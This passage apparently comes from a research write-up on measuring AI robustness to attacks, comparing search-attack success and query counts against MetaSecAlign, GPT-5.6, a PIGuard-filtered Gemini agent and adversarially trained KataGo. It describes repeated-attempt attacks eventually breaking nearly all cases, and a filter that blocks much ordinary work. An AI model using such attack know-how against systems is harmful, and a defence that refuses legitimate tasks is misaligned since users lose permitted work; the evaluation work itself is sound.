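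MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained on attacks, shows why a single point on the curve can mislead. A standard fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original model and 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The search attacker eventually broke 100% of cases with the original and 96% with MetaSecAlign, but among the cases it broke, the median number of queries before its first success rose from 14 to 37.

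Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt has the same independent chance q of success. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$S(k)=1-(1-q)^k.$$

A median of 14 attempts corresponds to a single-attempt success rate q of about 4.8%, and a median of 37 to about 1.9%. Training would have cut q by more than half, but the attacker would still succeed about 98% of the time within 200 attempts. The difference would matter little to an attacker unless each attempt was expensive or risked detection.

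GPT-Red's success rate of under 4% per attempt against GPT-5.6 doesn't show how success varies by scenario. By the same formula, if the chance were 4% in every scenario, 17 attempts would give an even chance of success. If all the successes came from a few weak scenarios, extra attempts on the others would achieve nothing. Plotting success against the number of attempts for each scenario could show the difference.

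A defence can also make attacks harder by blocking legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the PIGuard filter raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 13 to 46, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The curves are therefore comparable only between defenders that are about equally useful.

Tseng and colleagues plot the attacker's win rate against its training compute for KataGo before and after the nine rounds. When the final defender used 256 visits, a new attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to beat the original network. When the defender used 4,096 visits, the new attacker's win rate levelled off at 4%. Practice against nine generations of attackers thus seems to have made KataGo harder to attack only when it also searched more.

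Those two curves compare zero rounds with nine, and the attackers came from a single line of descent, so the curves do not show the effect of pool size. Vinitsky and colleagues, Pahwa and colleagues, and Kazari and Dán report results on pool size, but only as scores against particular test attackers, so their results do not show how an attacker's success grows with effort. A direct test would train defenders against one, three and ten attackers with the same total budget, then train several new attackers against each finished defender and record each attacker's success as it learns.

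The new attackers would need long training runs. Tseng and colleagues report that the original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against KataGo at high visits. If they had stopped just before that point, KataGo would have looked robust.
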